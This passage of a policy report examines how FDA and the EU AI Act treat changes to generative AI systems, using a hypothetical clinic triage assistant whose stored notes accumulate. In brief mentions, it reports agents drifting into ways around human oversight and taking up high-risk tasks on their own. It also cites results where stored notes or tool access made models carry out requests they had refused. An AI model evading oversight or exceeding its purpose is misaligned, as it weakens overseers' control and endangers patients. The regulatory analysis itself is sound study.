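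According to Hall Render, the file could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures, healthcare benchmark results, safeguards and commitments about updates. It would not authorise the model for medical use, and each manufacturer would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective.

The scheme could spare FDA from reviewing the same model separately for every device that uses it. The main doubt is whether vendors would take part. FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Innolitics thinks vendors might use such disclosures to attract medical customers, but those customers may be a small part of a large vendor's business. A master file also cannot describe what happens to the model in a particular clinic, because the vendor does not know the prompt, the tools or the notes.

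### Agents, tools and memory

FDA asks separately how it should evaluate agents that plan and carry out multi-step tasks or use external tools. It asks how autonomy, tool use, human oversight and chains of actions affect pass marks and supervision. The tenth benchmark element would test whether an agent plans within safe limits, notices when a tool returns an error and stops for human approval before an irreversible action. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA does not propose a separate regulatory framework for agents.

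Many healthcare agents may not be medical devices. Hall Render gives care coordination, clinical documentation and patient outreach as examples of uses that could fall outside FDA's jurisdiction. An agent that takes clinically significant action is more likely to fall within it, so the clinic assistant's triage would probably count as a device function even if its appointment booking did not.

Persistent memory appears to be missing from the discussion. The summaries by Innolitics, Hall Render, Arnold & Porter and Covington cover tools, multi-step action, long conversations and third-party models, but none mentions memory that lasts between sessions. The nearest topics are conversations that drift outside a device's scope and changes to the retrieval strategy. The first concerns a single conversation, and a retrieval strategy can stay the same while the notes it finds change completely. FDA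 recognises "ongoing model evolution" as a source of change, and a broad reading of that phrase might include memory, but the clinic assistant's model does not evolve.

### Responses to the paper

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* counted more than 500 submissions with widely differing advice. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two-part risk rating as a guide to evidence but opposes using it as a new system of device classes. It wants objective criteria, because two manufacturers might rate similar devices differently, and it fears that small differences in rating could lead to large differences in regulation. It also rejects broad claims of "competency" and prefers tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care.

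The Chamber also argues that a risk rating should reflect every step from output to clinical action, including review by any qualified person. This is reasonable, but clinics can reconfigure some devices. If the nurse's review lowers the assistant's risk rating, the rating is valid only while that review remains in place.

Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is convincing for the model and its safeguards, but it is harder to apply to memory, because clinic staff supply many of the notes and the manufacturer may have no right to read those that contain patient information.

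Some of the disagreement over monitoring predates the paper. When FDA asked in 2025 how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, the industry group AdvaMed warned against "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements" and said that existing quality rules were robust, MedTech Dive reported. The American Hospital Association argued that drift and hallucinations (plausible but false outputs) make it necessary to evaluate devices after deployment, according to 24x7.

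A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper would inform future guidance. On 3 November, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) still described policy as something FDA planned to develop. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. It also points out that FDA accepted the first change control plans in 2020, before Congress had legislated for them, so individual authorisations may show what the agency will accept before any guidance does.

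### A change plan for the clinic assistant

If the clinic assistant were an authorised device, its manufacturer could use a plan to cover much of what changes around the model. The plan would be weaker for changes that other people, or the assistant itself, choose.

| Part | What a plan could specify in advance | What it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Which successors qualify, and the tests and pass marks for each | How a future version will behave outside those tests |
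| System prompt | Permitted kinds of edit, and tests before each release | Local instructions, if clinics may add their own |
| Retrieval store | Who approves documents and when old ones expire | What future protocols will contain |
| Tool catalogue | Named tools, their permissions and tests for each | Changes that a tool's owner makes without notice |
| Persistent memory | Kinds of note, who may write them, size limits and expiry dates | What the notes will say and how they will combine |

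Memory is the worst fit for advance approval because a plan assumes testing before each release. The assistant may use a note within hours of writing it, so the note may already have affected several replies before anyone tests it. The plan must also assess how changes interact, and 4,000 notes form about eight million pairs. Finally, "The assistant will learn the practice's preferences" would hardly count as a specific change.

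It isn't clear whether a new note legally counts as a change to the device. A manufacturer could argue that FDA authorised a device that keeps notes, so adding notes is part of its normal operation, just as a patient database remains the same product when staff add records. No plan would then be necessary, but nothing would prompt a new test either. Lenz identifies this gap in the quality system rules, under which design changes trigger verification after release, while a generative device may drift without a design change. The opposite argument is that a note that alters triage has the same effect as an edit to the prompt, so the law should treat them the same way. Applied strictly, this could require an assessment many times a day. FDA has not chosen between these readings.

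A manufacturer could avoid the problem by releasing changes to memory on a schedule. The assistant would write new notes to a holding area. Once a week, software would add them to a copy of the clinic's memory, test the assistant with that copy on a fixed set of messages, and switch to the copy only if the assistant passed. Under the 2024 guidance, this would be a local, automatic update, which FDA is willing to consider.

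Running 299 test messages for each of 400 clinics would produce about 120,000 answers a week. At two minutes each, clinicians would need almost 4,000 hours a week to check them, so an automated judge would have to check most of them instead. The delay could also harm patients. If a patient reported on Monday that she had stopped taking a blood thinner, the assistant might not take account of it until the following week. The manufacturer could let facts about patients through immediately and hold back only notes about how to handle messages, but the note about reflux is both a fact about a patient and, in effect, a triage rule.

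Another option is to keep memory out of the most important decisions. Ordinary code could send every message that mentions chest pain to a nurse, regardless of the assistant's notes, and a plan could list the exact changes allowed to that code. FDA may already have cleared a device with a similar division. Innolitics reports that UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025, uses a language model for the conversation and a deterministic protocol underneath. Six months later, the Congressional Research Service knew of no authorised generative AI device, but it may have missed UpDoc or classed it differently. This design would make part of the clinic's triage much easier to certify, but the assistant could no longer use what it had learned about a patient to decide that chest pain was not urgent, even when it was right.

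## When does EU law require a changed AI system to be assessed again?

Under the EU's AI Act, the first conformity assessment of a high-risk system can also cover changes the provider plans to make later, much as an American change plan does. Any other change requires a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification". Legislators took this concept from older law on products such as lifts and toys, and it is hard to apply to software that may change every week.

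### What counts as a substantial modification

Article 3(23) defines the term. In the amended Act, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a change has to meet three conditions:

- It happens after the system has reached the market or entered service.
- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or it modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

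The requirements include risk management, data governance, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The Act does not say how much a change must affect compliance with them. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports a broad reading. It refers to changes that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. Recitals help to interpret the articles but do not create duties. On a narrower reading, a change affects compliance only if the system stops meeting a requirement. The rule would then add little, because providers already have to correct a non-compliant system.

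Article 3(12) defines the "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If the clinic assistant's instructions say that a nurse approves every reply, removing that approval arguably changes the assistant's intended purpose.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) applies the definition to a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. CERRE is a think tank whose members include regulators and companies, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the paper's series or contributed to it. The paper treats the first change below as likely to meet the definition and leaves the others open. The answers given here for the others come from the definition itself, where it provides one.

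| Change | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses the system for staff promotions, feeds it performance reviews and adds video analysis | Probably, unless the provider's assessment anticipated this |
| The retailer uses it for every job it advertises | Unclear; it still ranks applicants, but the provider assessed it only for entry-level jobs |
| The retailer regularly retrains it on the last 12 months of applications | Probably not if the provider planned for this, though accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
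| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off in the vendor's settings menu | Unclear; the code and training data stay the same, but the risks may not |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model, which significantly changes accuracy | Depends on whether the provider's assessment covered such a replacement |

How the law treats a change made in the settings menu depends on what the provider tested in the first assessment. If the provider tested the full range of settings, a retailer that stays within that range has made a foreseen change, but the same adjustment could be a substantial modification if the provider tested only the default.

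The definition also deals with one system at a time. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' surgical risk and others use the score to guide anaesthesia and set alarm thresholds. The scoring system's provider recalibrates it as planned, so the change is probably not a substantial modification. But the scores now mean something slightly different, and the alarm system may become less accurate even though nobody has changed it.

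### The duty to reassess and the exemption for planned changes

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after every substantial modification, even if the system stays with its current deployer. Recital 128 treats the modified system as a new one.

The same article exempts some changes in systems that "continue to learn" after release. A change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The exemption covers changes "to the high-risk AI system and its performance", so the provider should specify both what will change and how well the system will work afterwards.

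Point 2(f) of Annex IV requires the provider's documentation to describe the planned changes in detail, along with the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant. Point 2(g) also requires signed and dated test reports, including reports on the planned changes. For a recruitment tool that retrains itself every month, the documentation might name the data it will learn from, the lowest acceptable accuracy for each demographic group, and the check that blocks any update below that level.

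The exemption overlaps with the definition, which already excludes foreseen or planned changes in any system, whether or not it learns. On the most natural reading, every provider can plan changes in advance, but a provider whose system changes by itself has to describe them in more detail because nobody will review each change. Recital 128 describes learning as automatically adapting how functions are carried out. It is hard to say whether an agent's stored notes fit that description.

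"Foreseen" could be a very weak condition, because any provider can foresee that its supplier will release a new model without knowing anything about that model. CERRE argues that changes from continued learning must stay within the limits set in the original risk assessment. The same should apply to all planned changes. Otherwise, a provider could exempt every update by writing a single sentence that predicts "regular model updates".

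The Act has no equivalent of the FDA's detailed guidance on what a plan should contain. In recruitment and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system, so no outside body reviews the plan beforehand. CERRE calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice, because a broad assessment takes more work at the start but means fewer assessments later for both the provider and its customers.

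The Act also has no explicit rule about small changes that add up. Its definition of a substantial modification refers back to the initial assessment, so a provider should arguably compare each version with the one it originally assessed, as the FDA requires for 510(k) devices. CERRE suggests that providers might periodically check whether a series of minor updates has become substantial, but warns that this would add to their workload.

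It can also be unclear when a change takes place. Providers often test an update on a random share of their live users. CERRE points out that such a trial could count as either development or deployment of a modified system. The Act exempts development before release but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 requires a plan, registration and participants' informed consent for such testing. If the trial counts as deployment, the provider would have to reassess a substantial update before the first user tried it.

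### When a notified body has to examine the change

If a notified body issued the certificate under the Act's own procedure, point 4.7 of Annex VII requires the provider to tell that body about any change it intends to make that "could affect" compliance or the intended purpose. The provider must also report any such change it learns of in another way, which matters for systems that change through use. The notified body then decides whether the system needs a full new assessment or only a supplement to its certificate.

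This duty covers more changes than Article 43(4) does. It applies to any change that could affect compliance, and the wording makes no exception for planned changes. However, among the fields listed in the Act, the procedure applies only to some biometric systems. For the rest, the provider decides whether a change is substantial. It must record relevant changes in its technical documentation, which authorities can demand to see.

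A notified body's certificate also expires after at most four years in the listed fields and five years for AI in regulated products. Renewing it requires a reassessment even if the system has not changed. The Act sets no expiry date for a provider's own declaration of conformity, but the provider must keep it up to date.

### Whoever changes a system may become its provider

Under Article 25, a deployer or other third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk, and takes on the provider's duties, including the new conformity assessment. The same applies to a company that gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not previously high-risk. In one of CERRE's examples, a firm that builds a CV-filtering tool on a general-purpose chat system becomes the provider of a high-risk system, although the chat system itself is technically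 unchanged.

The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. Since the July 2026 amendment, this help expressly includes documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and technical access for testing, where relevant. The amendment also makes breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The original provider does not owe this help if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

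A general practice that substantially modified the clinic assistant would need a quality management system, full technical documentation and a new assessment, which hardly any practice could manage. The practice might not realise that it had become a provider. CERRE also finds no direct duty to notify the original provider of a modification, so that provider might believe it was still responsible.

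Article 25 is also written for changes that somebody decides to make. CERRE raises the case of a general-purpose agent that takes up a high-risk task on its own initiative. For example, a manager might ask the agent to fill a vacancy, and it might start ranking the applicants. Nobody has deliberately given the agent a new purpose, so it is unclear whether its vendor or the employer is responsible.

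### The Blue Guide

The concept comes from the Commission's *Blue Guide* on EU product rules (2022), which is guidance rather than law. As CERRE summarises it, a modified product counts as new if it meets three conditions. First, its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee. Second, the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased. Third, someone makes the modified product available or, where the relevant law covers this, puts it into service. The guide has a parallel test for software. Updates and repairs may count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance.

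The AI Act is stricter than the *Blue Guide* in two respects. A change counts under the AI Act if it affects compliance or gives the system a new purpose, whereas the *Blue Guide* requires a different hazard or a greater risk. An update that made a recruitment tool more accurate might therefore count even if it created no new risk. The AI Act also applies when the current deployer keeps using the modified system, even if nobody supplies it again.

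According to the *Blue Guide*, a manufacturer does not have to repeat tests or rewrite documentation for aspects of a product that a modification does not affect. If a lift gets a new control panel, for example, earlier tests of its cables should still be valid. This rule could make reassessing an AI system much cheaper, but the provider would have to show which results the change left intact. This is fairly easy for tests of a logging function in separate code, but much harder for tests of a language model's behaviour. *Behavior Beyond Text* found that models with tools sometimes carried out requests they had refused in chat, so a provider that added a booking tool could not safely reuse its old refusal tests.

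### How related rules treat software changes

The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group has published guidance on significant changes to medical devices, MDCG 2020-3, which it revised in 2023. CERRE recommends it as a model because it combines a decision flowchart with examples of significant and non-significant software changes. Engineers would probably find these examples more useful than an abstract definition. But the guidance covers devices that still rely on certificates under older EU directives, and manufacturers use it to decide whether a change ends that transitional arrangement. It is therefore closer to the AI Act's rule for systems already on the market than to Article 3(23).

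The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from January 2027, makes a definition of "substantial modification" similar to the *Blue Guide*'s legally binding. CERRE's rule of thumb for this kind of test includes whether the change requires new protective measures. If a robot arm learns to move faster and now needs a wider safety fence, that would probably be a substantial modification, whereas a more efficient movement inside the existing fence would not. The regulation's list of safety components includes those with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Legislators therefore expected some components to change in use, but the list does not specify when such a change becomes substantial.

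The Cyber Resilience Act (2024/2847) sets security requirements for hardware and software products. Its definition of substantial modification, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 26 Guidance*, covers a change after release that affects compliance with the essential cybersecurity requirements or modifies the assessed purpose. This is close to the AI Act's definition but has no exception for changes the manufacturer foresaw. According to CERRE, however, the Commission's draft guidance of March 2026 treated an update as substantial rather than routine if it introduced new or greater risks that the original risk assessment had not anticipated. Relevant factors included new attack scenarios and changes in the likelihood or impact of known risks.

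The Commission adopted the final guidance on 27 July 2026 after a public consultation, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* describes the guidance as non-binding and says that it includes 67 practical examples and explains several topics, including substantial modification. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group that had raised concerns about the draft, says the revisions reduce the risk that routine security fixes will bring disproportionate compliance burdens (Center for Cybersecurity Policy, *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, 2026). Reducing that risk is sensible, because a manufacturer that faces a new assessment for every fix has a reason to delay fixes.

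CERRE thinks the AI Act guidelines could borrow the method of this guidance but not its thresholds, which concern only cybersecurity. Engineers can often tell which functions a security patch affects, but a new language model may change any of the system's answers.

### What applies when

The July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules on which systems are high-risk, what requirements they must meet and what duties providers and deployers have. These rules, which include Article 25, will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed fields and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 43 is in a different part of the Act and has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it has no practical effect until the rules defining high-risk systems apply.

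Medical devices remain under the AI Act as well as their own legislation, so the duty to reassess after a substantial modification will apply to them. The amended Article 43(3) lists the points of Annex VII that apply to such products. The list includes audits and the duty to report changes to the quality management system, but not point 4.7, which requires a notified body to examine individual changes to the AI system. For medical devices, that duty must therefore come from device law.

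The overlap between the two laws may shrink. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product legislation already gives equal or better protection, and it may then limit the matching AI Act requirements. If it does, a change to an AI system would have fewer ways to affect compliance.

The clinic assistant might be high-risk on two grounds, as a medical device and as an emergency patient triage system, which is a listed use. If both apply, the amendment clearly requires it to follow the device procedure, but does not expressly specify which start date applies. On a literal reading, the duties for the listed use would begin in December 2027.

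Most of the AI Act, including Articles 25 and 43, no longer applies to machinery. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reporting, but the amendment does not mention the duty to reassess. The Machinery Regulation's own definition will therefore probably determine when a modified machine needs a new assessment.

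### Systems already on the market

Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that reached the market before the new duties begin, but if their design later changes significantly, the provider must comply in full. According to the amendment's recital 39, the exemption covers a "type and model" rather than individual copies. If a provider lawfully sells one copy before the duties begin, it can keep selling others without further certification while the design stays the same. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

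A company that sells the first copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027 could still sell the same design to private employers in 2031 without any assessment under the AI Act. This rewards companies for releasing products early and then not changing the design, even if they know how to improve it. A system with memory could also behave very differently by 2031 without any change to its design.

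Under Recital 177 of the AI Act, a "significant change" is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. The equivalence is imperfect because a substantial modification is a change the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment, and an older, exempt system has never had such an assessment under the Act. Its provider may therefore have no approved plan to rely on, so a monthly retraining that would be a planned change in a newer system could end the older system's exemption.

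### Missing guidelines and standards

*Article 96* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification. In June 2026, CERRE still described them as forthcoming, although the Commission had by then published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. The Omnibus sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on how the AI Act fits with product legislation, but none for the guidelines on substantial modification.

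CERRE wants the guidelines to list changes that do and do not qualify. It also proposes sorting changes by where they occur: in the model, in the surrounding system (such as new tools or prompts), in the safeguards, or in human oversight. It argues that routine updates should generally stay outside the rule so that providers are not afraid to improve their products. This would benefit the companies that support CERRE's work, but the argument is reasonable because a very broad rule would also discourage safety improvements. However, "routine" is hard to define, since an update can be routine for the engineers who make it and still change many of the system's answers.

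Harmonised standards, the European technical standards that providers can follow to show compliance, are late too. The Omnibus recitals cite this delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. If a standard set a minimum level of accuracy, for example, a provider could test a modified system against it. Without standards, two providers could make the same change and reach opposite conclusions about whether it affects compliance. Some manufacturers also need the standards to avoid using an outside assessor. Product law lets them assess their own products if they follow its standards. Under the amended AI Act, they can do this only if they also follow standards or official specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

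## Does accumulated memory count as a substantial modification?

Under the EU's AI Act, a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee it and it affects compliance or the intended purpose. The clinic assistant's 4,000 notes are hard to classify because the provider foresaw that the assistant would keep notes, but could not have known what they would say or how they would affect triage. The duties don't apply yet, so no court has had to decide whether foreseeing the note-keeping is enough.

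### Three ways an agent can change

Nannini and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms, including *anticipated adaptive behaviour* and *continuous learning*. Anticipated adaptive behaviour includes choosing tools from a documented list, learning from the conversation within a session and retrieving documents. It does not change the weights or architecture, and it is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it and assessed its risks. Continuous learning changes the weights after release, for example by fine-tuning the model on users' conversations. It may be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not cover it.

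The hardest case is *emergent behavioural drift*. An agent may find unexpected uses for a tool, combine tools to perform tasks outside its documented scope, or develop ways around human oversight. Nannini and colleagues also count persistent memory as this kind of drift if it gradually changes how the agent works.

These categories describe mechanisms, but the legal test depends mainly on what the provider foresaw. A system that retrains itself every month can stay within its original assessment if the provider planned for this, whereas a retrieval function that nobody tested might not. Memory fits two of the categories. The assistant's notes reach the model in the same way as the practice's documents, so the mechanism is retrieval, which Nannini and colleagues treat as anticipated behaviour, but the effect may be drift. *Spotlight on agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Bristows that adopts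 the same categories, says the three mechanisms can look identical from the outside.

### The case that memory growth is not a modification

The definition requires "a change to an AI system". The provider sold an assistant that writes notes, and it still does that after six months. Nobody has replaced a component or changed the software that stores and retrieves the notes. Recital 128's examples, a new operating system or software architecture, are changes an engineer makes to a system, whereas the system produces notes while working as designed.

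The Act's definition of an AI system also mentions "adaptiveness after deployment". Legislators therefore expected some systems to change their behaviour with use and still be the same system. If every adaptation were a potential modification, an adaptive system could rarely have a settled legal status.

Older product law gives this reading some further support. The *Blue Guide* test requires that someone make a modified product available or put it into service. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent's drift is continuous and involves no such event, since the same installed copy changes without anyone distributing anything. They call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework and regard it as a gap in the law. A provider could reply that courts should not fill the gap by treating ordinary use as a modification.

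### The case that it can be one

The opposite reading is based on the rest of the definition, which concerns the results of a change and does not require anyone to replace a component. CERRE counts revised system prompts and additional data sources among the changes that may affect compliance, and a stored note is a little like both. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, notes from harmless repair work nearly halved a coding agent's refusals of malicious requests. Hardly anyone would call that fall normal operation if the provider had caused it by editing the prompt.

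On this reading, "foreseen" must mean more than expecting that something will change. The exemption for systems that continue to learn supports this, because it covers only changes in performance that the provider determined in advance. A note that changes how the assistant sorts chest complaints arguably fits the description of such learning in the European Commission's *Recital 128*. Even if it doesn't, it would be odd to accept one sentence about "keeping notes" from a provider whose system writes its own instructions, while expecting a detailed plan from one whose system updates its weights.

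The second case seems stronger, but it applies only to some notes. Most notes probably leave the assistant well within the behaviour that the provider assessed, and unpredictable wording alone doesn't make them modifications. Memory growth is better understood as a possible cause of a substantial modification than as a modification itself.

### Can many foreseen changes add up to an unforeseen one?

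A reader's comment on the newsletter ailawdecoded describes the problem: "Each step is foreseen, the destination isn't." CERRE's example of a regularly retrained recruitment system shows how this could happen.

Suppose the original system shortlists 42% of male applicants and 40% of equally qualified female applicants. The provider's plan allows quarterly retraining as long as neither rate moves by more than two percentage points from the previous version. If the rate for women falls by two points each quarter while the rate for men stays the same, every update passes. After a year, the system shortlists 32% of the women, about three quarters of the rate for men. In general, a limit of $\varepsilon$ per step allows a total change of up to $n\varepsilon$ after $n$ steps.

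A provider could argue that no substantial modification has occurred, because the definition refers to "a change" and the plan covered each one. But it is hard to see how the provider foresaw a system that shortlists 32% of women if it never assessed one. The second argument is better, although the text doesn't settle the matter. CERRE suggests that the AI Office could introduce the periodic check on accumulated updates to keep leniency towards single updates from undermining the rule.

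The provider can avoid the dispute by also measuring each version against the original. With the same two-point limit, the second retraining would fail, because the rate for women would be four points below its starting value.

Memory is harder to control in this way because notes interact. The assistant's note about the Thursday heart clinic records a doctor's preference, and its note about reflux records patient history. A provider might have foreseen and tested both kinds of note. But together these two may lead the assistant to treat new chest tightness as routine, which neither would have done alone. The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but there may be no obvious date on which the modification happened.

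### Settings, new models and connected systems

The changes in CERRE's other cases are easier to identify than a gradual build-up of notes, but each has a counterpart in the clinic. A doctor who tells the assistant to send stable patients to the Thursday clinic does in words what the retailer does by adjusting its scoring weights. The vendor can test the extremes of a settings menu because its range is finite, but a text box for preferences has no such range unless the provider restricts what staff can enter.

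When a vendor swaps the foundation model, whether the change counts as a substantial modification should also depend on which notes the tests included. A provider that planned the swap but tested the new model only with an empty memory has not foreseen how it will handle six months of notes.

CERRE's hospital case shows how a planned change to one system can harm another that nobody has modified. In its chain of surgical systems, the planned recalibration makes risk scores for death or serious complications more accurate for elderly patients. A ward system uses those scores to set its alarm limits, and another system relies partly on the ward system's output to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

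Suppose the ward system applies tight alarm limits to patients with a score above 10%. The old version gave a frail 82-year-old a score of 12%, and the more accurate version gives her 9%. She now gets the looser limits, so the alarm sounds later if she deteriorates, and the bed system may suggest discharging her sooner.

On a literal reading, there is no substantial modification of the ward system, because nobody has changed it. Its provider still has to monitor how it performs after sale, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant. The hospital may be the only party that can see the whole chain, but it isn't the provider of any part. CERRE asks for guidance on how to locate the modification and who should be responsible for it.

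A similar problem arises when the company that runs the clinic's records stops including discontinued medicines in its summaries. This changes the system if the assistant's provider assessed the records tool as part of it, but changes only an input if the provider assessed the assistant alone. A provider should not be able to avoid reassessment by defining the system narrowly, so its assessment needs to state which inputs it relies on and in what form.

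### An agent whose purpose changes through use

The purpose of an AI system can also change gradually through use. CERRE gives the example of a company that licenses a general assistant for all its employees. Human resources staff start by asking it to summarise CVs, and some later ask for systematic comparisons of candidates. No manager has decided to install a recruitment system, yet the assistant may have become part of one. Memory could take the change further, because the assistant might store what a manager liked about earlier candidates and emphasise the same qualities in later summaries. A general assistant has usually had no conformity assessment for a specific purpose, so there is no baseline for judging the change.

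The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make many vendors responsible as providers of high-risk systems from the start. If a vendor presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes such uses. It would therefore matter less who first used the assistant to compare applicants.

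This approach doesn't help when a vendor clearly excludes recruitment in all its materials and the agent starts ranking applicants anyway. The guidelines are also a non-binding draft. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when a deployer or other third party becomes a provider.

### Can anyone sell a high-risk agent with untraceable drift?

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift cannot currently be placed on the EU market. They reason that a provider must be able to show that its system still behaves as it did when assessed, which means distinguishing real changes from random variation between runs. This requires a replayable record of the agent's tools, memory and permissions. Without that record, nobody can measure whether a substantial modification has occurred, so the provider cannot show that it meets the requirements on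 human oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and post-market monitoring.

The legal text supports much of this argument. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to log events that help identify a possible substantial modification. Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout the system's life. If a system continues to learn, its provider must also limit feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A provider that did not know what its agents had stored would have trouble meeting these requirements.

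But the conclusion goes further than the articles do. None of them requires a provider to replay a system's past state, and Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. The argument also makes little distinction between drift that can't be traced and drift that can't be detected. Suppose the provider tests copies of the clinics' memories every month and finds that recognition of urgent messages has fallen from 97% to 93%. Even if it never traces the fall to particular notes, it can disable memory or send those messages to a nurse. That provider might well comply, while one that can't detect the fall is in a much weaker position.

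Nannini and colleagues describe a minimum route to compliance, with regular snapshots, monitoring against the original assessment, automatic alerts and a written procedure for judging changes. But they also say that providers of systems with several agents cannot currently get the evaluation tools they need to demonstrate conformity, because none have been published. If that is right, the conclusion would keep even careful providers of such systems off the high-risk market. They overstate one piece of evidence by calling Rath's work on drift an "empirical study" when its data came from a simulation, though their legal argument doesn't depend on that work.

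The word "currently" was also premature. The paper appeared in April 2026, before legislators postponed the high-risk duties. Because of that delay, the AI Act does not yet stop anyone from selling such an agent on these grounds, though other laws may, including those on medical devices.

Bristows describes the difficulty as one of proof and doesn't repeat the claim that these agents are barred from the market. It says the provider should document the assessed system as a fixed reference point and keep comparing the live system with it. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that the existing rules cover agents but doesn't discuss memory or drift, and it describes the Commission's views as "only preliminary". In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a working group of early-adopter companies complains that the definition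 of a substantial modification "remains vaguely described".

A settled official position may take a while. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that in November 2026 agents were still only a possible topic for the AI Office to seek the forum's advice on.

### How broad can the first assessment be?

A provider can reduce later disputes by assessing more at the start. Three descriptions of the clinic assistant show both the benefit and the limit of this approach:

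- "The assistant has an empty memory." This is easy to test, but the first stored note takes the assistant outside the description.
- "The assistant holds up to 5,000 notes of four specified kinds and recognises at least 95% of urgent messages." This takes far more testing, but most ordinary use then stays within the assessment.
- "The assistant adapts to the practice over time." This covers every possible memory and costs almost nothing to write.

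The last description is too vague because no test result could show that the assistant no longer fit it. An assistant that learned to ignore chest pain would still be adapting to the practice. A useful description has to rule something out, preferably by specifying both what the memory may contain and how well the assistant must perform.

Providers have a commercial reason to prefer vague wording, especially where they assess their own systems, but the European Commission's draft guidelines call for unambiguous descriptions of functions and intended use. Data protection law may also force providers to be more specific. According to Nannini and colleagues, Spain's data protection authority considers persistent memory a high-risk area for compliance. It expects agents to keep memories for different users and purposes separate, observe strict time limits and let people have their data erased.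 These limits would make the range of possible memories smaller and easier to describe. But providers would also have to account for erasure in their tests, because deleting a memory can change a system's behaviour just as adding one can.

### Who answers for drift caused by ordinary use?

A deployer becomes the provider if it *makes* a substantial modification. A receptionist who corrects the assistant, or a doctor who states a preference, is using a feature as the provider intended. It would be hard to argue that either has made a new AI system. If such use takes the assistant outside the assessed limits, the original provider should normally remain responsible, because it decided what the assistant could store and how much influence the notes would have.

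The answer should change when staff use memory to get round the instructions. Suppose the manual says the assistant must treat every new chest complaint as urgent, and a manager stores a note telling it to treat them as routine on busy days. The manager has reconfigured the system, and whether he used a note or a settings menu shouldn't matter. Between these cases are many notes whose writers did not realise they were setting a rule. A provider that wants deployers to take responsibility for those notes should at least tell them which kinds are safe to store.

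Even deployers who are not providers have duties under the AI Act. They must follow the instructions, monitor the system and tell the provider about risks they find. They may also be responsible under other laws. Nannini and colleagues report a February 2026 warning from the Dutch data protection authority that organisations remain fully accountable for the security and data protection risks of the autonomous agents they deploy. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, which takes effect in December 2026, producers are strictly liable for damage caused by defective software. A clinic could be answerable for a leaked patient record while the assistant's producer is liable for an injury caused by a software defect.

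In practice, the provider and the clinic may each lack information they need. The provider might see that performance has fallen but not be allowed to read patients' notes, while the clinic can read the notes but has no performance baseline. A contract could address this by requiring the clinic to run the provider's tests on the clinic's copy of the memory and send back only the scores.

### The clinic assistant after six months

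We assume that the assistant is a high-risk system, that the duties already apply and that its instructions require a nurse to approve every reply. The changes since the first day then have different consequences.

| Change | Who caused it | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt for shorter replies | Provider | Probably not, if the provider planned it and triage still meets the stated limits |
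| Record summaries that omit discontinued medicines | Records supplier | Unclear; depends on whether the assessment included the records tool |
| Old and new chest pain protocols side by side | Practice staff | Probably not, but the practice should remove the old one |
| Booking tool | Practice manager | Probably, unless the provider's assessment covered it |
| Routine replies without a nurse | Practice manager | Probably; it changes a stated condition of use |
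| 4,000 notes | Staff and the assistant | Not in themselves, but yes if they take triage outside the assessed limits |

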